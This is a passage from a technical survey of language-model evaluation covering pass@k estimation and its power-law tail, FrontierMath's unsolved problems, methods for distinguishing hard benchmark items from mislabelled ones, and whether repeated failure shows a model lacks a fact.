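The formula works only when k is at most n, so it can't estimate pass@100 from ten runs. It is also imprecise when k is close to n. When k equals n, the estimate for an item is 100% if any run succeeded and 0% otherwise.

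### Why the last items take so many runs

Brown and colleagues ran several models up to 10,000 times per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 82.9% at least once within 100 runs and 98.44% within 10,000, which leaves two problems unsolved. The curve roughly followed

−log(pass@k) = a·k^(−b)

with a = 1.33 and b = 0.43, which gives 83.2% and 97.5% for those two points. This is a power law: multiplying the number of runs by ten always divides −log(pass@k) by the same number, here about 2.7.

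Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out why this is surprising. For a single item, −log(pass@k) is close to (1 − p)^k when k is large, and that falls exponentially, which is much faster than any power law. They prove that the slower decline of the average comes from the success rates near zero. If the density there behaves like

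f(p) ≈ C·p^(b − 1)

for some positive constants C and b, then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a benchmark whose average follows this power law must have a density of that form near zero.

A short derivation in Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, shows where the exponent comes from. When pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) is almost equal to the share of unsolved items, which is the integral of (1 − p)^k f(p). For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so only success rates of around 1/k or less contribute much. Replacing f(p) with C·p^(b − 1) and substituting z = kp gives

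C·k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ e^(−z) z^(b − 1) dz,

and the remaining integral is the definition of Γ(b). The Beta(0.5, 0.5) benchmark has C = 1/π and b = 0.5, so the unsolved share should be about 1/√(πk). That is 17.8% for ten runs and 5.6% for 100, against exact values of 17.6% and 5.6%.

In k runs, a model solves at least once most items with success rates well above 1/k and few of those with rates well below it. The share of items with success rates below 1/k shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). Halving the number of unsolved items takes four times as many runs if b = 0.5 and about seven times as many if b = 0.35.

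Schaeffer and colleagues tested this using Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models, a family of small open models, on the same number of MATH problems. The models did so poorly that even the easiest problem often had a success rate of only 1% or 10%. After the researchers allowed for that maximum, a curve with a power-law tail near zero fitted the distributions of success rates well, and the exponents it implied closely matched those measured directly from pass@k.

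They also report that −log(pass@k) fell exponentially on each problem. This is weaker support than it seems, because the standard formula calculates a problem's whole curve from only c and n, and the result falls almost exponentially for any data. Checking whether runs are independent requires a separate test, such as Fortuna and Bertalanič's, which found almost no correlation between answers to numerical questions.

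The power law can't continue forever on a real benchmark. A set of 128 problems has a lowest nonzero success rate, so once only a few problems remain unsolved, the gap between pass@k and 100% shrinks exponentially. If some problems have a success rate of exactly zero, pass@k levels off below 100%. A good power-law fit up to 10,000 runs therefore doesn't show that Llama can solve the last two MATH problems.

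None of the eight Pythia models solved any problem from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, in 10,000 runs per problem. The 95% upper bound on the success rate for each problem is therefore 0.03%. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

### Lucky answers

The more often a model tries, the more likely it is to get an answer right by luck. Pythia-160M, a small model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems on a single run and 57% within 10,000 runs. Brown and colleagues counted a run as correct if its final answer was right. Many MATH answers are short numbers, so some of the successful runs probably reached the right number through bad reasoning.

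Multiple-choice tests are much worse in this respect. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks, including the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond. They estimate that choosing the best answer from all the models' runs would cut the error rate by 82% compared with the best single model. Their formula extends pass@k to a panel by multiplying the failure chances of all the models:

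1 − (1 − p₁)^k × (1 − p₂)^k × … × (1 − p_M)^k

It assumes a perfect judge that recognises any correct answer. On a four-option question, such a judge would also pick out the lucky guesses.

Most of the extra correct answers found by more runs are of no use without a reliable way to identify them. A correct answer that appears once in thousands of runs, for example, will not win a majority vote. Brown and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on MATH, choosing its final answers by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 runs, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

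### Estimating the tail with fewer runs

Since 10,000 runs per item are expensive, several researchers have tried to predict the later part of the curve from the earlier part. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, assumes that the success rates follow a Beta distribution. With B as the beta function, his formula is

pass@k = A × (1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b)).

Levi works with failure rates, so a and b are swapped in his paper. For large k, the part in brackets approaches 1 as a power law with exponent a. The exponent was typically about 0.35 when fitted to Brown and colleagues' curves for mathematics and programming. The factor A is the share of items the model could solve with unlimited runs.

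Levi also derives similar curves by assuming instead that all items are equally hard but runs are correlated, so each additional run adds less than the one before. These curves also fit the data well when k is large. So the shape of a pass@k curve alone doesn't show that very hard items slow its rise. The success rates of individual items are better evidence.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the most common way of predicting pass@k, which is to fit a straight line to its estimates on logarithmic axes. The estimates all come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and some are much more precise than others. The line may also fit only the early part of a curve that bends later. In their tests, this method often predicted success rates above 100%. They also find that Schaeffer and colleagues' method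 of sorting success rates into bins puts too many items near zero and so underestimates pass@k.

Their alternative fits the Beta distribution to the raw counts. If an item's success rate comes from Beta(a, b), the probability of s successes in n runs is

C(n, s) × B(a + s, b + n − s)/B(a, b).

A program finds the a and b that make the counts for all the items most probable, then calculates pass@k from them. An item with no successes needs no special treatment. Items can have different numbers of runs, so the researchers give each new run to the item with the fewest successes so far, or to the one with the fewest attempts if several are tied. For large k, an easy item's exact success rate matters little, because a few runs will solve it whether the rate is 25% or 75%.

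The tests used MATH and CodeContests problems with 10,000 recorded runs each. From at most about 100 runs per problem, the method predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 more accurately than both older methods. The benefit of favouring hard items could not be separated from that of the better fit on these data, although simulations with a few very hard items among many easy ones showed a large gain.

Meir and colleagues' Reset-and-Discard method is a simpler way to save runs. The model attempts every item once, the evaluator removes the solved ones, and the model attempts the rest again. On a benchmark with Beta(0.5, 0.5) success rates, ten rounds on 1,000 items take about 3,500 runs instead of 10,000 and give the same share of items solved at least once. However, an item solved in the first round has only one run, so the evaluator can't use the results for a histogram of success rates.

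The rounds also reveal the exponent. If the original distribution is Beta(a, b), the items that are still unsolved after n rounds follow Beta(a, b + n), and the next round solves an average share a/(a + b + n) of them. With R_n as the number of unsolved items after n rounds,

R_n/(R_n − R_(n+1)) ≈ (a + b + n)/a.

This is a straight line with slope 1/a when plotted against n. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval's programming problems, the first 15 rounds gave an exponent of 0.34, the same as pass@k measured over up to 100 runs gave.

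By the same formula, items with no successes in n runs have an average success rate of about a/n when n is large. With an exponent of a = 0.34, the average is roughly 3% after 10 runs and 0.3% after 100. Items on such a benchmark are never solved because the evaluator's budget allowed too few runs.

None of these estimates can show that an item is impossible. A Beta distribution gives no group of items a success rate of exactly zero, so Kazdan and colleagues' method predicts that pass@k will eventually reach 100%. Levi's ceiling allows for impossible items, but over a limited range of k, a low ceiling can look like a long tail of very hard items.

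### Does sampling have a blind spot?

Repeated runs might also fail to solve items that the model could solve in another way. Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hard or Just Unreached?* with four open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on 1,000 items each from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Each model first attempted every item six times at a temperature of 0.7. These runs left 5% to 8% of the GSM8K items and 29% to 44% of the MATH items unsolved.

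The researchers then made six runs with greedy decoding. One was an ordinary run. In the other five, they overwrote the model's activations (the numbers that a layer passes to the next) at the last token of the prompt, using a different replacement in each run. The replacements were zeros, two kinds of random values, a shuffled version of the original activations, and the activations of the token that marks the start of a text. Across the two mathematics benchmarks, the six runs solved 10.3% to 22.9% of the items that sampling had missed. The ordinary run alone solved at most 6%.

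Zhou and colleagues conclude that sampling has a "persistent blind spot". The altered runs support this only if they solve more of the missed items than six more ordinary samples would. The paper doesn't report that comparison, but an appendix gives the number of unsolved items after up to nine ordinary samples. The table uses these counts for six model-benchmark pairs. The last column is a projection that assumes the number of unsolved items keeps falling as a power law at the rate seen between six and eight samples.

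| Model and benchmark | Unsolved after 6 samples | Solved by 6 greedy and altered runs | Solved by 2 more samples | Projected for 6 more samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, GSM8K | 58 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 83 | 19 | 8 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 51 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, GSM8K | 54 | 11 | 8 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 287 | 42 | 18 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 291 | 30 | 21 | 48 |

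Two more ordinary samples solved 67 of these items, more than half as many as the six greedy and altered runs, which solved 120. Six more samples are projected to solve about 150, though this projection is rough, especially for GSM8K, where the counts are small. Even so, the figures don't suggest that sampling is especially weak on these items.

Another test in the same paper showed a much smaller effect. The researchers kept the total number of runs per item fixed, at two to nine, and replaced one ordinary sample with a run in which they overwrote the activations with their average over the prompt. This reduced the number of unsolved items by an average of 1.66 per 1,000 and helped in eight of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

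The altered runs also come from a modified model, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't show that the original model would ever find those answers. Matching the reference answer isn't always a sign of ability either, because the reference answer can be wrong. One of their three worked examples gives $20 as the difference between two hourly wages of about $11.

### FrontierMath in October 2025

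FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, is a good test of how long unsolved problems stay unsolved. Most answers are large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are very rare. When Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems.

In October 2025, the best score on a single run of FrontierMath was 29%. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI took the 290 private problems in the three lower difficulty tiers and counted those that any model had ever solved. It used 32 runs of GPT-5 on every problem and 95 runs of other models and set-ups that it had already collected.

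| Runs (N) | GPT-5, solved at least once | ChatGPT Agent, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

Together, the 127 runs solved 165 problems, or 57%. Different models mostly solved the same ones. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other system had solved, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14, probably because it was the only system that could search the web.

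Epoch AI then estimated how many more questions these models could solve with additional runs. Each doubling of the number of runs had added about one percentage point less than the one before. Continuing that pattern added about 7 points for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent together. Epoch AI allowed another 6 points for the remaining models, which brought the estimated ceiling to 70%.

This figure depends heavily on how the gains shrink. If they shrink by a constant proportion, as they do when a power law approaches a ceiling, ChatGPT Agent alone would reach close to 70% instead of 55%. GPT-5's ceiling would barely change, at about 50%. Its curve had already flattened more than a simple Beta distribution can account for. A Beta distribution that matches GPT-5's first two values gives 52% after 32 runs, but GPT-5 reached 46%. A group of problems with a success rate of zero would explain the difference.

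Epoch AI ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved, and every run failed. It concluded that there was no "gold mine" of problems that 100 more tries would solve. But this result is compatible with up to 26% of the unsolved problems, or about 32 of 125, being solvable in that many runs. Epoch AI also notes that it can't distinguish a small success rate from zero with its data. For example, if a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it needs about 709 runs for an even chance of success.

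### What happened to the unsolved problems

Some of the unsolved problems were faulty. Epoch AI had assumed an error rate of 10%, which it considered cautious, and concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was out of reach for the models of the time. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It corrected 123 problems in the three lower tiers and removed 5 others from them, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The corrected problems were not all impossible to get right before, but errors in the answer key were part of the reason for the 70% ceiling.

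Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, with 50 research-level problems in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the best model scored about 5% at launch and that all the models tested had together solved three of the problems. Epoch AI said on its website at the time that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

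By September 2026, models had solved every problem in Tier 4 at least once. The revised version has 43 problems, after 12 corrections and 7 removals. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on it, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Astra also solved the last unsolved problem. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

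The 2025 ceiling was an estimate for that year's models and for other tiers, so these results are consistent with it. But they show that past failures reveal little about what future models can solve. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI proposed that later gains on problems some model had already solved would mean better reliability, while gains on never-solved problems would mean new capability. Models had solved only three Tier 4 problems when the tier launched, so nearly all the progress there was on previously unsolved problems. Some of that progress came from corrections to the problems and graders. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded that a faulty grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2.

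Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes eleven attempts by a language model at a problem in arithmetic algebraic geometry written for Tier 4. Only one attempt reached the correct answer, although the eleven together covered most of the solution. The Wilson interval for the success rate is 2% to 38%. If the true rate is one in eleven, a single run would fail 91% of the time, and six runs would all fail 56% of the time. The chance of no success in 32 runs would be about 5%.

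Current models still solve additional problems when given a larger budget. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave several systems ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven with one query per problem, for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a program that coordinates many calls to the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Because ProofCouncil does more than resample, the two extra solutions may be due as much to the coordination as to the number of attempts.

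*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 problems that no mathematician had solved as of August 2026. A computer program checks every proof, which rules out lucky guesses. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while four other models solved none. 3DM's *OpenAI强力新模型！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026) reports that Astra solved three more when the researchers raised the budget. Together, all the attempts at those five problems cost more than $220,000, about ten times as much as the standard test of all 68.

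## Telling hard questions from faulty ones

If a model fails a question on all fifty runs, the question may be too hard for it, or the reference answer may be wrong. FrontierMath's unsolved problems included both kinds. Checking every question by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers use the pattern of failures, including which models gave which wrong answers, to decide which questions to check first.

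### Why label errors gather among the failures

When the reference answer is wrong, the grader rejects correct answers, so the question's success rate stays low however good the model is. The rate can even fall as models improve, because weaker models sometimes make the same mistake as the answer key. Better models succeed more often on valid questions, so faulty questions make up a growing share of the failures as models improve.

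Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula for the result. If a share π of the items is faulty, and the model fails a share c of the faulty items and a share f of all items, the faulty share of its failures is

πc/f.

Suppose 3% of a benchmark's items are faulty and the model always fails them, so c = 1. The table compares a model that scores 80% with one that scores 96%. The ten-run columns assume that success rates on the valid items follow the Beta(μ, 1 − μ) distribution, which Wang found to fit many models.

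| Score | Wrong runs | Faulty share of wrong runs | Items never solved in ten runs | Faulty share of never-solved items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 15% | 5.7% | 52% |
| 96% | 4% | 75% | 3.1% | 97% |

Most of the weaker model's wrong answers are real mistakes, but three quarters of the stronger model's come from faults in the benchmark. The scores also understate the difference between the models. The published error rates differ by a factor of five, while the error rates on valid items, 17.5% and 1.0%, differ by a factor of 17. In practice c is usually below 1, because a model can match a wrong key by guessing or read an ambiguous question as its writer intended.

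Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects they show. Two teams had already used human reviewers to relabel its 50,000 validation images, and according to the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the images that a single older classifier missed, 28% had a wrong label. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group missed, 61% did. Only 11% of those 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are what the maker of a hard benchmark would want. Running the classifiers again on eight new random crops of each image did not help to separate hard images from faulty ones. The classifiers gave the original label 0.7% of the time.

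These figures also imply that a wrongly labelled image was more than 12 times as likely as a correctly labelled one to have its label missed by all 66 classifiers. Even so, the 1,892 images contain only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels. At least one classifier matched each of the others.

Benchmarks that keep only the items models fail can collect faulty items along with hard ones. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, and 32% of those taken from ImageNet have no correct label. ImageNet-A is an exception. It was also built from images that a classifier got wrong, but human annotators then selected the ones with a single clear object. In Guo's study, one annotator who saw no model outputs found wrong labels on 10% of a sample from ImageNet-A, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

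ImageNet has more label errors than many text benchmarks, and image classifiers differ from language models. But Guo found a similar pattern in VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. On 19% of the questions, fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer. Among the questions that all six vision-language models failed, that share was 66%.

### The same wrong answer on every run

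Zhang and colleagues used their 50 runs per item to look for label errors in GSM8K. They compared each item's success rate with a consistency score, which measures how closely the model's answers agree in meaning. There are usually many ways to get a hard problem wrong, so a model that can't solve it should give varied answers. If the model keeps giving the same answer and it is marked wrong, the model may be right and the answer key wrong.

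One GSM8K question asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that the answer key has 150, but the correct total is 240. A competent model will answer 240 on nearly every run and be marked wrong.

Zhang and colleagues selected the 18 items that Llama 3.1 70B solved on at most 10% of runs and that had a consistency score of at least −0.8. They read these items and judged eight (44.4%) to be mislabelled or ambiguous. They estimate that about 5% of GSM8K is faulty, so 18 items picked at random would contain about one faulty item.

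The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the hit rate is wide, from 25% to 66%. If 5% of the items are faulty, there are about 66 of them, and the screen found only about an eighth. It is likely to miss a question with two reasonable readings if the model switches between them, because the answers will then look inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the hit rate is not high and suggest combining several models.

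### Failures of the strongest models

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used several leading models to clean up fifteen older benchmarks. They inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the reference answer where only that was wrong, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They called the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

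Across the fourteen benchmarks without images, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected the answers to another 26. HotpotQA, a reading test, was the worst affected. It lost 86 of its 250 questions, often because nobody could list all the acceptable answers. In their GSM8K sample, they removed 26 of 300 questions and corrected one, together 9% of the sample, although their summary gives an error rate of 5%.

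For most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from label errors. But the models also made real mistakes. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model scored 100%, although developers had begun to drop GSM8K from their reports because they assumed the last 5% of errors was noise. On one kind of question, which asked for the second of two events, several models named the first more than 85% of the time.

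Reading every question that any model fails is practical only when there are few such questions. On a harder benchmark, the evaluator needs to rank the failed questions, and a simple way is to count how many of the ten strongest models miss each one. The strongest models should do best on a valid question, so if they fail one that weaker models solve, the reference answer is suspect.

### Does success rise or fall with ability?

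Land and Bikel's test applies the same idea to the whole panel. It uses the four-parameter version of item response theory, in which the probability of a correct answer is

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

As before, θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty, a its discrimination and c the floor for guessing. The new parameter d is the upper asymptote, the success rate that a model would approach as its ability increased. It should be close to 1 for a valid item and low for an item with a wrong reference answer, which even the best model will rarely match.

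Ranking items by d does not work well. In Land and Bikel's data, 12,357 of the 19,164 fitted items had a d above 0.999, so d could not rank them against each other. The fitting program also sometimes settled on a poor solution. It gave one mislabelled item a d of 0.73, which made the item look only mildly suspicious.

Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0. With d = 1, the formula gives a curve that rises with ability from c to 1. With d = 0, it becomes

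P = c(1 − σ(a(θ − b))),

which falls from c to 0. The test score is the average log-likelihood per model under the falling curve minus that under the rising curve. A positive score means that the falling curve fits better.

Suppose five weak models and five strong models answer two items. Three strong models and no weak ones solve the first item, while three weak models and no strong ones solve the second, so both items have a 70% failure rate. For the second item, a falling curve can give the weak models a 60% chance of success and the strong ones almost none, for an average log-likelihood of −0.34. A rising curve fits best when it is flat at 30%, which gives −0.61. The test score is the difference between these values, +0.27. The same calculation gives −0.27 for the first item.

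The panel had 114 models from 2023 to 2026, chosen so that no two gave nearly the same pattern of right and wrong answers. They answered 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four were preference benchmarks, in which the model picks the best of two or more replies to a prompt. The other three were GPQA-Diamond and multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K.

Land and Bikel removed items with tied, invalid or unanimous answers, then estimated the models' abilities from the 16,300 items on which better models tended to do better. This kept suspicious items from distorting the ability scale. They then held the abilities fixed and ran the two fits for every item. The falling curve fitted better for 874 items, or 5%.

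To find out how many flagged items were faulty, they had GPT-5.4 read each one together with other models' arguments for and against the reference answer. The table shows the share of top-ranked items that GPT-5.4 judged mislabelled, for each of four ranking methods.

| Ranking method | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling curve against rising curve | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Failures among the ten strongest models | 89.0% | 91.5% |
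| Failures of all models, weighted by ability | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| Failures of all models, weighted equally | 80.0% | 73.5% |

The ordinary difficulty score, in the last row, is the weakest of the four. It puts the hardest valid items next to the mislabelled ones because it ignores which models failed. Counting the failures of the ten strongest models gives most of the improvement without fitting any curves. An IRT fit does not help by itself. When Land and Bikel ranked items by low discrimination in a two-parameter fit, 72.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled.

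The curve comparison also needs a large panel. With 57 models, its precision in the top 100 was still 97%, but it fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. With seven models, a simple count of failures did slightly better, at 75%.

The 95% figure leaves out items that GPT-5.4 labeled subjective, meaning that either answer was acceptable. If those count as faults, 81% of all 874 flagged items were faulty, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. The 95% figure also mostly describes preference benchmarks. One of them, RM-Bench, accounted for 596 of the 874 flags, while the three factual benchmarks had 30% of the items and less than 4% of the flags.

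The test flagged so many RM-Bench items partly because the benchmark's hard version pairs a very short reply, which counts as correct, with a detailed reply that contains a planted mistake. Some of the short replies are useless. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, and the "correct" reply just restates the task in a sentence. The test flagged 32% of the hard chat items.

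Other errors came from older benchmarks. A calculus problem asks how far a hawk's falling prey travels, and the correct answer is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned it into a multiple-choice question with 198.7 metres as the answer key, and JudgeBench, a preference benchmark, copied the mistake. In the flagged MATH items that Land and Bikel examined by hand, two options were the same answer in different notation.

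The test cannot score items that every model fails, because their results contain no trend. Land and Bikel inspected the 27 items that all 108 text-generating models had failed, and judged 22 mislabelled and five subjective. Nearly all of these offered only two options, so models that were unsure would have picked the reference answer about half the time. Unanimous failure is much weaker evidence of a fault on a benchmark such as FrontierMath, where lucky guesses are very rare.

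Flagged items can also help identify models whose scores are suspect. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which rates replies instead of writing them, agreed with the reference on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark's labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

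*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built to be harder than the tests leading models had mastered. Guo lists it among the benchmarks whose questions all current models had to fail. By the arithmetic above, a benchmark built this way will accumulate label errors unless experts check its questions carefully.

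Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, compared the chemistry and biology answers with the published literature and found about 29% of them wrong or misleading. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions in response. Scale AI ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

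*HLE-Verified* (2026) covers the whole exam. Its reviewers first checked each component of every item and accepted 668 items (27%) without changes. They then repaired and rechecked another 1,143 (46%). They marked the remaining 689 (28%) as uncertain because the available experts and evidence could not settle whether the items were valid. Some of the repaired items may have had correct answers, since a flaw in any component could lead to a revision. The uncertain items are the hardest for evaluators to use, because they can't tell whether a model failed due to a hard question or a faulty one.

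In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, because removing faulty questions, hard ones or both can make the set easier. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies one run per question, so the results can show that many models fail the same question but not whether one model would give the same answer again.

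### What the screens get wrong

Strong models can agree on a wrong answer. Manrique and colleagues found that when models failed a multiple-choice question on Colombian law, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet the researchers classed only one of the ten hardest questions as flawed and one as ambiguous. The flawed question had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Another question depended on a court ruling that was too recent for the models' training data. Two more asked about a resolution whose text was missing from the prompt. Those two may have had correct answer keys, but they were not a fair test without the text.

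The curve comparison has the same weakness. Land and Bikel treated the 165 GPQA-Diamond items as correct because experts had written and checked them, but the comparison flagged six. On these six, the weaker models answered almost at random, while the stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong option. A wrong key would produce the same pattern. Some of the six may be faulty, since one asks for "the most common sources" of hidden errors in genomics, which is open to debate. Land and Bikel conclude that a high score is reason to have an item reviewed but not to change its label.

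If the reviewer is another model, it may make the same mistake. Land and Bikel's ranking hardly changed when they removed GPT-5.4 from the panel, but GPT-5.4 could still share an error with the other models. When Land and Bikel read the highest-scoring items themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 sometimes supported the reference answer on questions that were a matter of taste.

Guo's results show that model judges can be very poor at finding wrong labels. Two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, together found 68% of the wrong labels among ImageNet images that classifiers had failed on. But on a sample from ImageNet-A, they found only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had found.

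Deleting every flagged item also makes a benchmark easier. If Zhang and colleagues had removed all 18 of their flagged GSM8K items, Llama 70B's score would have risen from 95.3% to about 96.5%. More than half of that gain would have come from deleting the ten valid items. But a benchmark can stay hard after careful review. Guo took 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed showed only the labelled object. A separate group of 36 models scored 22% on the full set and only 44% on the confirmed images.

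Correcting wrong labels instead of deleting the items can also take credit away from models, because some of their answers matched the wrong labels. On the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's score rose by 8 points when Guo accepted the correct labels as well as the original ones. It rose by 1 point when only the correct labels counted, because the model lost credit for some answers that had matched wrong labels. A review of failures alone misses these errors, so evaluators should also check a random sample of the items marked correct.

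## What repeated failure shows about factual knowledge

If a model gets a factual question wrong on every run and experts have checked the answer, the obvious explanation is that the model lacks the fact, because a stored fact should appear in its answers at least occasionally over many attempts. Researchers have tested this argument by separating encoding from recall. A model encodes a fact if its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, store it. A model recalls a fact if it gives that fact when asked.

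### Sorting facts by repeated answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed a method called SliCK to identify facts that were probably new to Google's PaLM 2-S model (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*). Their questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covered relations such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. They asked the model each question in ten different prompts, each starting with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions and answers. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. They counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the reference.

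| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers correct | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers correct, but not all | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer correct, but at least one sampled answer correct | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers correct | 36% | 1.8% |

For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on other questions about the same relations. The categories predicted its accuracy well. Even with different training mixes and much longer training, the model never answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown questions correctly. The Unknown label was less reliable when the researchers sorted the facts with fewer than ten prompts, since the fine-tuned model then correctly answered more of the Unknown questions.

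Low accuracy after fine-tuning shows that these failures persist, but not that the facts are missing. Both tests ask for a fact with a short question, no supporting passage and no chance to reason before answering, so a model that stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it when asked this way would fail both.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used the same categories to study how models lose facts. They asked each question 20 times, with new examples in the prompt each time. They did most of their experiments on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which they fine-tuned on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. On facts outside the training set, accuracy fell from about 93% to 80% for HighlyKnown facts and from 64% to 43% for MaybeKnown facts.

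Accuracy on the WeaklyKnown facts, by contrast, hardly changed with the mixed training, but it fell from about 16% to between 4% and 5% when the model trained only on HighlyKnown facts. That training contained no new facts that could have replaced the old ones.

Another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues makes it unlikely that the model runs out of storage. Fine-tuning on a million new facts about invented places with city-like names lowered accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts by 39 points. When the places had random identifiers for names, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, although the model learned both sets completely. They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones about similar things. They suggest that some of the lost facts may still be in the parameters, and that fine-tuning has only damaged the model's ability to recall them.

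Facts can also move out of the Unknown category without any training on them. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama 3.1 8B ten facts that it had failed to give under any of ten prompts. Afterwards 111 facts had gone from never correct to always correct, so at least 101 of them were not in the training set. A fact can look unknown because the model refuses to answer, and the original model had refused in 21% of the 111 cases. It had refused 15% of all the questions, while the fine-tuned model refused none. A fact can also look well known because the model's default answer happens to be right. In 27% of the 111 cases, the fine-tuned model gave an answer that it had started to overuse. The most common answer after this kind of training was the French town of Alençon, which appeared 9,393 times.

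### When 1,000 samples miss the answer

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that models store but fail to produce even with many more attempts. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and leave little room for dispute.

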